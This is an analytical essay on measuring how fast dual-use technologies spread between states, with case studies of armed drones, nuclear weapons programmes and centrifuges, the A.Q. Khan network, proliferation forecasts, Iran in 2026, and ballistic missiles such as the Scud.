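# How fast dual-use technologies spread between states, from nuclear weapons to AI

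## How to measure the spread of a technology between states

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military or security uses. States have acquired such technologies at very different speeds. The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and over the next 25 years four more states tested one: the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Israel, which most observers have counted as nuclear-armed since the 1960s, makes six, going by the dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Armed drones took a different course. The United States tested an armed Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, in early 2001. In November 2026 Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* had entries for 54 states. (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance. These are large reusable aircraft, unlike the small drones that explode on their target.)

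The difference between six nuclear states and 54 drone states may reflect faster spread, but the two numbers also measure different things. All six nuclear states built their own bombs, some of them with help, since nobody sells a finished one. Most of the drone states bought their aircraft, and 24 of them got their first from Türkiye after the start of 2021. Whether technologies in general now spread faster depends a good deal on what one counts and from which date.

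### Terms

European Union law treats any item, including software and know-how, as dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the EU's control list, which includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation equipment. A company needs a permit to export a listed item from the EU. It also needs one for an unlisted item if the buyer intends to use it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such rules are called supplier controls, and they are meant to slow the spread of a technology by restricting exports of goods, services or knowledge.

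In *Double or Nothing*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2020) defines dual-use technologies more narrowly, as those that their makers intended for civilians but that armed forces can also use. By this definition, a nuclear warhead is not dual-use, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for it are, because they also make reactor fuel. The wider definition is better for a comparison that covers both weapons and civilian products, though a finished weapon and the industry behind it can spread at different speeds.

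Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users, whether they invent it again, buy it, copy it or steal it. The sociologist Everett Rogers described diffusion as a kind of communication, a definition Lin-Greenberg teaches at MIT in *Emerging Technology + International Security*. It fits weapons surprisingly well. Montgomery points out that the biggest secret about the atomic bomb was at first that it would work, and the United States revealed this by using it. Proliferation is the diffusion of a weapon or weapon-related capability to additional states. A holder is a state that can use a capability itself, whether it built or bought it.

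A state has a latent capability if it could make a weapon quickly but has not made one. For nuclear weapons, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, ties this to the skill and plant needed to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent fuel. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and that only ten of them went on to build arsenals. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate* (Bleek, 2017) also arrives at 31, but it counts countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme. Exploring a programme shows intent rather than means, and a country can have either without the other. The spread of nuclear weapons can therefore be measured in at least three defensible ways, by counting the countries that explored a programme, those that could build a bomb, or those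 that built arsenals, and the dates can also be disputed.

### The measures, and how they disagree

Four numbers describe the speed of spread. The first-follower lag is the time between the first state's demonstration of a capability and the second state's. The ten-year and twenty-five-year counts are the numbers of states, including the first, that have the capability ten and twenty-five years after the first demonstration. Build time is the time between a state's decision to develop a capability and its first working example.

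Take an invented case, a new sensor that finds submarines.

| State | Decides to build | Has a working sensor | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | year −5 | year 0 | builds it |
| B | year −6 | year 2 | builds it |
| C | year 3 | year 14 | builds it, then exports it |
| 27 others | never | years 16 to 25 | buy it from C |

The sensor's spread looks very fast by its first-follower lag of two years, but very slow by its ten-year count of two states. Its twenty-five-year count is 30. Build times are five, eight and eleven years, so the sensor is hard to make and did not get easier to make. The 27 states that bought it have no build time.

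The lag was short because B had started before A and the two programmes ran side by side, so it does not measure how hard A was to follow. A government that knew only the lag would expect the sensor everywhere by year 5. In year 10, a government needed to know how far C had got and whether C meant to sell, which none of the four numbers shows. If it looked only at the count that year, it would think the danger had passed.

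Build time is also a flawed measure because it reflects obstruction by other states as well as the difficulty of the technology. Montgomery estimates that North Korea, a prime target of export controls, took 20 to 25 years to develop nuclear weapons. A state that nobody was trying to stop might have needed far less time.

### Where spread stalls

All of these numbers record arrivals. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, an essay from 2025, looks at what happens on either side of arrival and divides spread into four stages:

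- **Diffusion**: new users gain access to the technology. (Montgomery keeps the word for this stage alone, a narrower use than the ordinary one.)
- **Adoption**: they put it into production or wide use.
- **Integration**: they alter their existing systems to incorporate it.
- **Stabilization**: other states react, and try to contain the spread or roll it back.

Outsiders can do most about access. They can restrict exports, tighten computer security, watch shipments more closely or sabotage equipment.

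Attempts to adopt a technology tend to fail for domestic reasons. Montgomery gives most weight to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from plans and manuals. A state may have a complete blueprint and still not know why the designers chose one metal over another. It may also lack engineers, supplier industries, money, or an organisation able to experiment and learn from its failures.

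A state that gets a technology working can still fail to integrate it, because the government is badly run, the armed forces dislike change, or nobody has a strong motive to continue. Lack of motive is hard to study, as Montgomery admits, but it seems to have kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring nuclear weapons. South Africa built them but had no clear threat to use them against, never integrated them into its forces in any significant way, and later dismantled them.

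Arms control belongs to the last stage, as do norms, confidence-building and what Montgomery calls distinction strategies. In a distinction strategy, a state shows that its dual-use facilities serve civilian ends, for instance by letting inspectors in.

Montgomery tests the scheme on the network of A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, for Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Measuring access alone would overstate how well the technology spread. Urenco had already abandoned the design before the theft, and the plans had gaps and errors and didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop its eventual centrifuge, while countries that worked out a simpler type on their own took an average of two. Libya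 barely unpacked its parts. Because all the customers used the same components, American and British intelligence could track the shipments, in one case from the factory to a ship that the authorities stopped in 2003.

Montgomery concludes from this that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation on balance. This strong claim rests on a guess about what Pakistan, Iran and Libya would have managed without Khan, and the 2020 paper concedes that such net effects are difficult to measure. North Korea fits the claim poorly. It chose the better of the Pakistani designs and was probably making the parts at home by 2009, which no doubt enlarged its stockpile, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and depended little on Khan's network.

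There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that access to nuclear technology is not enough to produce a weapon. Using data by Matthew Kroenig, Montgomery traced at least 14 transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to twelve states between 1958 and 2002. Four of those states, China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, ended up with nuclear weapons. Five got the technology working but produced no weapon, and Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted it.

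Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, as Lin-Greenberg presents it, reduces the internal barriers to two: a technology's cost per unit and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The higher either one is, the slower the technology spreads. The theory rates the spread of chemical warfare as fast, nuclear weapons as medium and aircraft carriers as slow. By design, it doesn't cover why states want a weapon, which is a serious omission if Montgomery is right about Sweden and Japan. "Medium" is also a relative term, as Kenneth Waltz, whom Montgomery quotes, called the spread of nuclear weapons "glacial".

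### Buying, renting and making

A state that buys a finished product gains access to it, but perhaps nothing more. Jordan acquired six Chinese CH-4B drones in 2016. Its air force was unhappy with them by late 2018, and Drone Wars (2019) reported that Jordan had put them up for sale. The 2026 list still includes Jordan, with a note that the aircraft have reportedly left service.

A state that rents a technology gets its effects, but the supplier keeps the capability. When UN investigators asked in 2023 about Turkish drones in Somalia, Türkiye replied that they belonged to its own base in Mogadishu and that it had given none to the Somali authorities. In eastern Libya, Reuters reported Chinese and Turkish drones at an airbase of the Libyan National Army, which has no known ability to fly them, so contractors probably do. Poland both owns and rents drones. It has bought 24 from Türkiye and leased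 American Reapers, which contractors were to operate at first. The owner of a rented system can withdraw it at short notice, and the same is true of anything delivered as a service, including satellite images and AI models.

A state that buys a technology and has trained crews to operate it counts as a holder, but a state that only rents it does not. By that rule, the count of 54 states with armed drones is probably a little too high, because Somalia, Libya and Jordan are doubtful cases.

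A state that can make a technology can replace losses, change the design, and sell it. The Turkish army received its first six Bayraktar TB2 drones in 2016, and within a decade Türkiye had become the main exporter. One new maker can add dozens of holders, as state C did in the invented case. Montgomery notes that a state without production at home either depends on foreign suppliers, which exposes it to sabotage, or gets by on the few samples it has. North Korea imports first and then learns to make its own version. Such cases blur the line between buying and making. Algeria builds a modified version of an Emirati drone, and analysts suspect that Pakistan produced its Burraq under a Chinese licence.

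Whether states make a technology themselves or buy or rent it determines which states an agreement to restrict it would have to include. If a few exporters refuse to supply it, most buyers and renters go without, but a state that makes its own has to be a party to the agreement.

### Why every count is uncertain

Year zero for armed drones could be much earlier than 2001. According to AINonline's *Armed UAVs have track record* (2006), the American company Ryan Aeronautical dropped 250-pound bombs from a Firebee, a target drone, in 1964 and fired guided missiles from a later version in the early 1970s. Lewis (2026), in *Firebee*, a film for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats the 1970s flights as forerunners of the laboratory's recent unmanned aircraft. The earliest date that Drone Wars gives for any second operator is 2004. The first-follower lag is therefore 40 years and the twenty-five-year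 count is one if year zero is 1964, but the lag is three years and the count is 54 if year zero is 2001. The same technology can rank first or last depending on the date chosen. The later date is the better choice because the aircraft that other states acquired resemble the Predator much more than the Firebee, but whoever measures the spread has to make that choice and state it.

The date for the second state is also uncertain. British crews flew American Predators over Iraq from 2004, and Britain began flying its own Reapers over Afghanistan in October 2007 and first used one in a strike in May 2008. Britain's lag is therefore three, six or seven years, depending on which of these counts as having the capability. The number of states counted also depends on definitions. Fortune's *These countries have armed drones* (2016) put it at "at least 10" and warned that the full answer depended on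 the meaning of "weaponized drone". Drone Wars leaves out states that have only one-way attack drones, and a list that included them could be longer. Measuring build time requires a date of decision, which some programmes never had. South Africa's nuclear programme, for example, grew partly out of mining.

A stated rule can deal with most of these problems, but not with secrecy. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Soviet leadership wanted to hide its first nuclear test in August 1949 and did not know that the United States had a system for detecting one. An American weather aircraft picked up traces of the test within days. If it had found nothing, the four-year lag between the first two nuclear states would have looked longer, and American intelligence would have had no reason to doubt it. According to a CIA history, an estimate of 24 August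 1949, five days before the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Some cases remain unsettled for decades. Palestinians reported strikes by Israeli drones from 2004, but Israeli officials first admitted to them in July 2022. A flash over the South Atlantic in September 1979 may have been a nuclear test, and the Wilson Center describes American intelligence analysis of whether Israel, South Africa or both were responsible. Summaries of the same study can also give different figures. The Belfer Center's summary of a paper by Bleek gives 17 as the number of countries that launched nuclear weapons programmes, while the summary on the co-publisher's site gives 16.

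Secrecy mostly makes counts for recent years too low and lags too long, because hidden holders are discovered late. For weapons that governments like to show off, counts can instead be too high and lags too short. Turkmenistan paraded armed TB2 drones in 2021 and 2022, and Drone Wars counts it among the 54 but does not know whether the drones are operational.

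## Nuclear weapons

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. The table follows the dating rules in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. It counts each project from the government's commitment to build a bomb to the first successful test or, if there was no test, the first usable weapon.

| State | Project begins | First bomb | Years taken |
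|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 1952 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | about 1973, no announced test | 15 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1974 | about 1979, no announced test | 5 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | about 1990, first test in 1998 | 18 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009, after a failed test in 2006 | 29 |

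The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons four years after the United States. Three states had them ten years after the United States first did, and six had them after twenty-five years, or five on Hymans's later date for Israel. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea are the only clear additions in the 56 years since then, and no state has acquired them after North Korea.

Montgomery counts South Africa as the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it truly possessed. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and sent them to Russia over the next five years, but Moscow had kept control of their use.

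### Fissile material and the centrifuge

A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making this fissile material is the most difficult step, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a state then has to extract it from the spent fuel. Uranium is mined, but only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is only slightly heavier, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by weight repeatedly.

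The number of stages an enrichment plant needs depends on the separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a machine's enriched output divided by the same ratio in its waste. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, which requires raising the ratio to about 1,250 times its natural value. Gaseous diffusion, an early method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, has a separation factor of at most 1.004, so it needs at least about 1,800 stages. A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a fast rotor, which presses the heavier isotope towards the wall, and has a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. At 1.2, about 40 stages could be enough, and Wood and colleagues give 30 to 40 for a first-generation centrifuge.

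The gas centrifuge made uranium enrichment much cheaper. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit into a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

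Centrifuges are also much easier to hide. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre and a centrifuge plant about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant, so infrared cameras cannot distinguish it from other buildings. It leaks so little gas that sensors more than a few kilometres away cannot detect it. A plant built openly is also a risk, because most power reactors run on enriched uranium and a government can always say that it wants fuel. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant large enough to supply one commercial reactor could begin switching to weapons material within days and make enough for dozens of bombs a year.

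American officials worried early that gas centrifuges would spread. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive. Two years later American intelligence intercepted Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked out a reliable centrifuge bearing as a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and persuaded him to repeat the work in Virginia. The US Atomic Energy Commission then paid a contractor, Union Carbide, to find out how hard it would be for others to build the machine. A team of at most 15 people had a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months, by Kemp's account, quoted by the National Security Archive. The Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* describes a Union Carbide report which concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped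 country could build a small plant in secret.

The supply of fissile material can still limit a state's arsenal after its first test. Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026), in *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, find that China accumulated so much fissile material so early that strategy, rather than supply, determined the size of its arsenal. North Korea has less, which still limits the number and types of weapons it can make. In other respects, it benefited from starting later. In six tests over eleven years, it progressed from simple devices to what it says is a hydrogen bomb, without the long exploratory test series of the American and Soviet programmes.

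### Why later projects took longer

Hymans found that later projects took longer, although they should have been quicker if the hardest step had become so much easier. Governments had launched 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects by 2012. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria had failed or given up, and Iran's project was unresolved, as it still is some 40 years after it began.

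The average of 17 years is weak evidence because it comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. The success rates are more convincing. If the starting date made no difference, there would be only about a 0.6% chance that all seven projects without a bomb would be among the later ten. This result depends on what counts as a dedicated project. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany as a state that only explored the idea. If it were included, the early projects would no longer all have succeeded, but later projects would still have succeeded less often. Hymans reports that the other available lists of projects show the same trend.

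Hymans blames poor management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and technicians to work carefully and report bad news, and they do this best when their superiors respect their professional judgement. Political leaders find it hard to interfere in technical decisions in states with strong civil services, but under personal rule they interfere constantly, especially when they badly want the bomb. Most of the early projects were in states with strong civil services, and most of the later ones were in states under personal rule.

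*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) describes how Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team in 1987 how long the first machine would take. The engineer thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave the team 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first run. After ten years and about $1 billion, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium.

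China, also a poor dictatorship, seems to contradict the theory, since it built a bomb in only nine years. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise above political loyalty and shielded the scientists from Mao's campaigns. This explanation may well be right, but when a project in a badly run state succeeds, one can usually find a good manager in it afterwards. Testing the theory therefore requires a measure of the quality of state institutions that does not depend on knowing which states got the bomb, and Hymans admits that this quality is hard to measure precisely.

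Three other explanations compete with this one. The most obvious is export controls and inspections, because the slowdown began at about the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hymans replies that the controls were weak until the 1990s. The IAEA and Western intelligence services missed most of Iraq's programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

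Bad management is a good reply to the claim that controls stopped the projects that defied them, but it doesn't address the possibility that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed which states tried to build nuclear weapons. If well-run states such as Sweden and Japan stayed out after 1970 partly because of the treaty, the remaining candidates would be worse managers on average, and the later projects would look slow even if no export control ever worked. Bad management would then explain why those projects failed, but the treaty would partly explain why nearly all of them were badly managed.

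Military strikes have a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programs. Israel's bombing of a half-built Iraqi reactor in 1981 caused Saddam to turn vague intentions into a dedicated project, according to Hymans. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iraq's defeat ended the project. Syria's effort apparently never recovered from an Israeli raid on its reactor site in 2007. Strikes don't explain why the programs in Brazil, Yugoslavia and South Korea failed, since none of them was bombed.

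Weak motivation explains more failures than Hymans allows. The argument against this explanation is that leaders lose interest because a project is going badly, and that France succeeded in six years although several of its prime ministers tried to bury the decision. But Montgomery puts Brazil among the states that stopped for lack of a clear motive, and thinks Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip. That leaves perhaps Iraq and Yugoslavia as clear failures of organisation, and Libya as a mixed case. Yugoslavia's failure was unusual. Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, but many of the scientists he had sent to Western laboratories chose careers abroad.

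Money does not seem to have mattered much, since the states that failed had a higher average income per head when they started than those that succeeded. The choice of material does not seem to have mattered much either. Apart from the United States, which used both, six states first succeeded with plutonium and three with uranium.

### Twenty countries and their centrifuges

Kemp came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same decades. Kemp's study of centrifuge development in twenty countries draws on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. Fourteen countries had developed centrifuges with a "minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). Kemp thinks that technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s,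 when the projects Hymans studied were slowing down.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kemp measured how long it took states to get a centrifuge working, while Hymans measured the full time from a political decision to a bomb. They also looked at different states. Kemp's list includes countries like Italy and Sweden, which had competent engineers but never built a weapon, while Hymans counts only governments that had decided to build one. A competent state that wanted the bomb would probably get it quickly, which is consistent with both findings.

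Kemp and Hymans do disagree about how many states lack the necessary competence. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp grants that a state must know how to run a research programme, but names only Libya and possibly Iraq as cases where politics and bureaucracy got in the way. He expects such problems in "a small subset" of future candidates, while Hymans expects them in most developing countries. The record since 1970 favours Hymans, though it consists of only ten projects. Kemp also concedes that technical barriers make internal weaknesses worse, which helps to reconcile the two views. For example, an export control that would only inconvenience a Swedish programme could stop a Libyan one.

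The disagreement matters less for policy, because both doubt that governments can do much more by restricting technology. Kemp would rather work on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, which are mainly fear and status.

### The Khan network

After India's 1974 nuclear test, A.Q. Khan brought stolen plans and a list of European contacts home to Pakistan from Urenco. From the late 1980s, his network sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints abroad. Iran received its first delivery in 1987. Iraq turned down an offer because it suspected a trap, and relied on disaffected German engineers. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant, along with blueprints for a bomb.

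Montgomery claims that the designs slowed their recipients, partly because of how the machine worked. A long rotor separates more uranium, but as it speeds up it passes through a speed at which it starts to bend and may break. Khan's design joined several short rotors with flexible bellows to get past that point. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine, with a single rotor that stays below the dangerous speed. When it switched to Khan's design, it had to change all its enrichment plans and lost time. Iran and Libya received the difficult machine without the people who understood it. Khan later said that they lacked the infrastructure, the trained staff and the know-how.

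Iran did not run its first complete set of 164 linked centrifuges until 2006, 19 years after the first delivery. It recognised that the design was poor, but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. The shared design also helped Iran's enemies, since knowledge of it was used to create the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges.

The delay was real, but its length is uncertain. Pakistan took four years longer to develop its centrifuge than the average for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. Many of those countries were richer, so Khan's drawings can't be the whole reason. Even if they were, four years would be less than a quarter of the 18 years Pakistan needed to build a bomb. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes also competed with each other, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

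Iran's later history also counts against calling Khan's network a success for nonproliferation. Iran struggled with a bad centrifuge for two decades, but it learned to build better ones, and by June 2025 it had a stockpile of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. Iran probably progressed more slowly with Khan's parts than it would have with a good, simple design, but without a seller it might never have started.

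### Capability without weapons

The failed weapons projects that Hymans describes are few compared with the states that could have built a bomb and chose not to. Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31 countries as having had the capacity, and 21 of them never acquired an arsenal. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium today but have no nuclear weapons.

Kemp thinks that most such states are satisfied with having the option. They depend on trade and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and building a bomb would put those ties at risk. Stopping short may also have a military benefit, since Fuhrmann and Tkach report preliminary evidence that other states are less likely to threaten or attack a country with a latent capability. If that is right, latency gives a government some of the deterrence of a bomb with much less expense and risk, although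 Iran's recent experience shows how badly that deterrence can fail.

Officials have put the number of states that could build a bomb within a few years at more than forty. Hymans distrusts such counts because a country can have the equipment without an organisation able to use it. Iraq had large, well-stocked nuclear facilities in 1991 but was still a long way from a weapon. A count of latent states is probably best read as an upper limit on how many could succeed soon, and it has very little to do with how many will try.

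### Sixty years of forecasts

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, compared American intelligence estimates and independent studies since the 1940s with what happened. Nearly all of them predicted too many nuclear states, and the independent experts were less accurate than the intelligence agencies.

In 1957 US intelligence estimated that Canada, France and Sweden could make nuclear weapons within a decade using only their own resources. Three years later the National Planning Association, a private research body, listed twelve countries that could make them within five years, of which only three ever did. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more states might have the bomb within ten years. A month later Kennedy spoke publicly of 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. Four new nuclear states emerged between that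 speech and the end of the 1970s: China, Israel, India and South Africa.

All four were on McNamara's list of eight, alongside Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. In the memorandum, McNamara had also rated how much each country wanted a bomb, but Kennedy left that out of his public remark. Leonard Beaton, a British analyst who had been fairly optimistic in 1962, wrote in 1966 that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, but the actual number that year was eight.

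Yusuf's main explanation is that early forecasters looked at technology and neglected intent. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Only four countries had built them by then. Kennedy's range was a poor forecast of how many states would have nuclear weapons, but a decent guess at how many would eventually be able to build them.

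Forecasters were better at predicting which countries would get the bomb than when. Every state that got it had appeared on at least one list of likely candidates, but the Soviet Union got it earlier than expected and India later. American analysts expected China to use plutonium in its first test, but it used uranium. Forecasts of an Iranian bomb have been premature for a generation. Hymans recounts that most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and that later estimates moved the date to 2005, 2010 and then 2015.

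The forecasts may have overestimated proliferation partly because governments acted on them. McNamara's memorandum compared the prospects with and without a test ban, and Beaton said that arms control could change the outcome. Governments that believed the warnings had reason to negotiate the NPT and to offer their allies protection, and Yusuf finds that such guarantees held proliferation back. There is no way to tell how many of the predicted nuclear states would never have built weapons anyway and how many changed course because of the warnings.

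### Iran in late 2026

Iran is now the main test of several of these arguments. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for twelve days, and they attacked the country again in 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes most of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. The exception is a plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA the day before the 2025 strikes began but has never let the agency inspect. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

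The agency has also been unable to check Iran's stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss a return of inspectors while it is under threat of attack. Iran did admit inspectors to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have demanded full access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

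Hymans predicted in 2013 that bombing Iran could hasten its first nuclear weapon, because an attack would rally reluctant scientists behind the government. The political part of that prediction looks fairly accurate so far. In September 2026, members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument within the country's leadership. On 23 November, Dmitry Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, quoted the legislator Ebrahim Azizi as saying that deputies had the will to pass the withdrawal bills, which were registered but had not yet become law.

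Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon, and there is no public evidence that it has built one. The strikes destroyed equipment that took decades to assemble, but they also ended the inspections that other governments relied on to track Iran's progress. If Iran is now enriching uranium at a small hidden plant, of the kind that Union Carbide described some sixty years ago, the outside world may not find out in time.

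## Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile uses its rocket engines only at the start of its flight, then coasts and falls to its target. Analysts call it short-range if its range is less than 1,000 kilometres and intercontinental if its range is more than 5,500. Short-range missiles have reached about thirty states, most of which bought or inherited them. Only five states have land-based intercontinental missiles, and India's place among the five is debatable.

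Germany flew the first ballistic missile, the V-2, in 1942. It could carry a one-ton warhead 320 kilometres. Fifteen years later the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, could carry 5.5 tons over 8,000 kilometres, according to Open Nuclear Network's *The Next 50 Years of Missile Proliferation* (2021).

| | Any range (mostly short) | Intercontinental, land-based |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | Germany, 1942 | Soviet Union, 1957 |
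| Second state | United States, 1946 | United States, 1958 |
| First-follower lag | 4 years | about 1 year |
| Ten-year count | 2 | 2 |
| Twenty-five-year count | about 12 | 3 |
| Recent count | about 32 | 5, including India |

The four-year lag is a poor guide to how hard the V-2 was to copy, because the Americans were firing captured missiles. The Soviet Union flew its own copy in 1948. The one-year lag for intercontinental missiles comes from two programmes that ran side by side, as in the hypothetical case of the submarine sensor. The 1967 figure of 12 is an estimate. By then China and France were flying their own missiles, and both superpowers had supplied allies.

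The number of states with ballistic missiles has hardly changed this century. *Global Missile Proliferation* (Arms Control Association, 2001) counted 33, and the association's later inventory lists 31, omitting Azerbaijan and Bulgaria and including Romania. The inventory also leaves out Algeria, which bought Russian Iskander-E missiles in 2017, according to *Current Trends in Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Maitre and Héau, 2020), so the true number is probably closer to 32. Other counts vary more. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), a Washington research institute, counted 35, while the US Defense Department wrote only of "over 20", as quoted in *Ballistic Missile Technology Advances, Proliferates* (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The count depends heavily on whether it includes old missiles that may no longer work. Afghanistan is on the 31-state list, although nobody seems to know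 what became of its Scuds.

The number of states with intercontinental missiles is also uncertain. PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2* lists the United States, Russia, China, India and North Korea as having land-based ones, and puts a question mark against Israel. India's Agni-V has a listed range of 5,200 kilometres or more, which may fall just short of the intercontinental threshold. Britain and France launch theirs from submarines, and including them brings the total to seven, not counting Israel.

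### The Scud and its copies

The most widespread ballistic missile is the Scud, a Soviet design. Its most common version, the Scud-B, carries about a ton over 300 kilometres. Open Nuclear Network attributes its popularity to a fairly simple design that is easy to reproduce. About a dozen countries had Scuds in 1987, according to Karp in the 2012 assessment *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, new states kept the missiles on their soil. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Ukraine are all on the 2001 list because they inherited missiles this way, without having decided to acquire them. The Arms Control Association could not later confirm Georgia's missiles.

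North Korea got its first Scuds from Egypt, either in 1976 or between 1979 and 1981, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea Missile Overview*. It had flown its own version by 1984, so copying took between three and eight years. In 1985 Iran agreed to help pay for production in return for an option to buy, and by 1987 North Korea had the missile in serial production. Iran then fired North Korean missiles in its war with Iraq, which gave North Korea performance data that would otherwise have required many test flights.

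This account may overstate what North Korea did on its own. In October 2010 it displayed the Musudan, a missile that looked as if it was derived from a Soviet submarine-launched missile. Karp cites a later analysis that found North Korea had relied on Russian missiles and technology even for the Scuds it exported. If that is right, some of the supposed copies were re-exports, and a state working alone would need longer than three to eight years.

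38 North's *North Korea’s Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011) ranks North Korea as the leading exporter of ballistic missiles since 1987, ahead of Russia and China. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2011), a news item on American intelligence estimates, puts the total at some 500 missiles, most of them Scud types at about $1 million each. North Korea had exported about 420 of them by 1993. Pollack, in *Ballistic Trajectory*, argues that demand then fell, so the sudden drop in exports after 1993 may not be a success for export controls. Part of the reason was that North Korea had sold production equipment to many of its customers. They could then make missiles themselves, and by the late 1990s they mostly wanted parts and materials.

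Countries that had bought missiles also began to sell them. North Korea enlarged the Scud into the Nodong, which has about twice the thrust and flies 1,200 to 1,500 kilometres, and passed the design to Pakistan and Iran in the 1990s. Iran also modernised the Scud into the Qiam, which it supplied to Syria and to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Maitre and Héau report that Syria has also made its own version of an Iranian solid-fuel missile since 2008. A Soviet design thus reached the Houthis through Egypt, North Korea and Iran, and Moscow could influence only the first sale.

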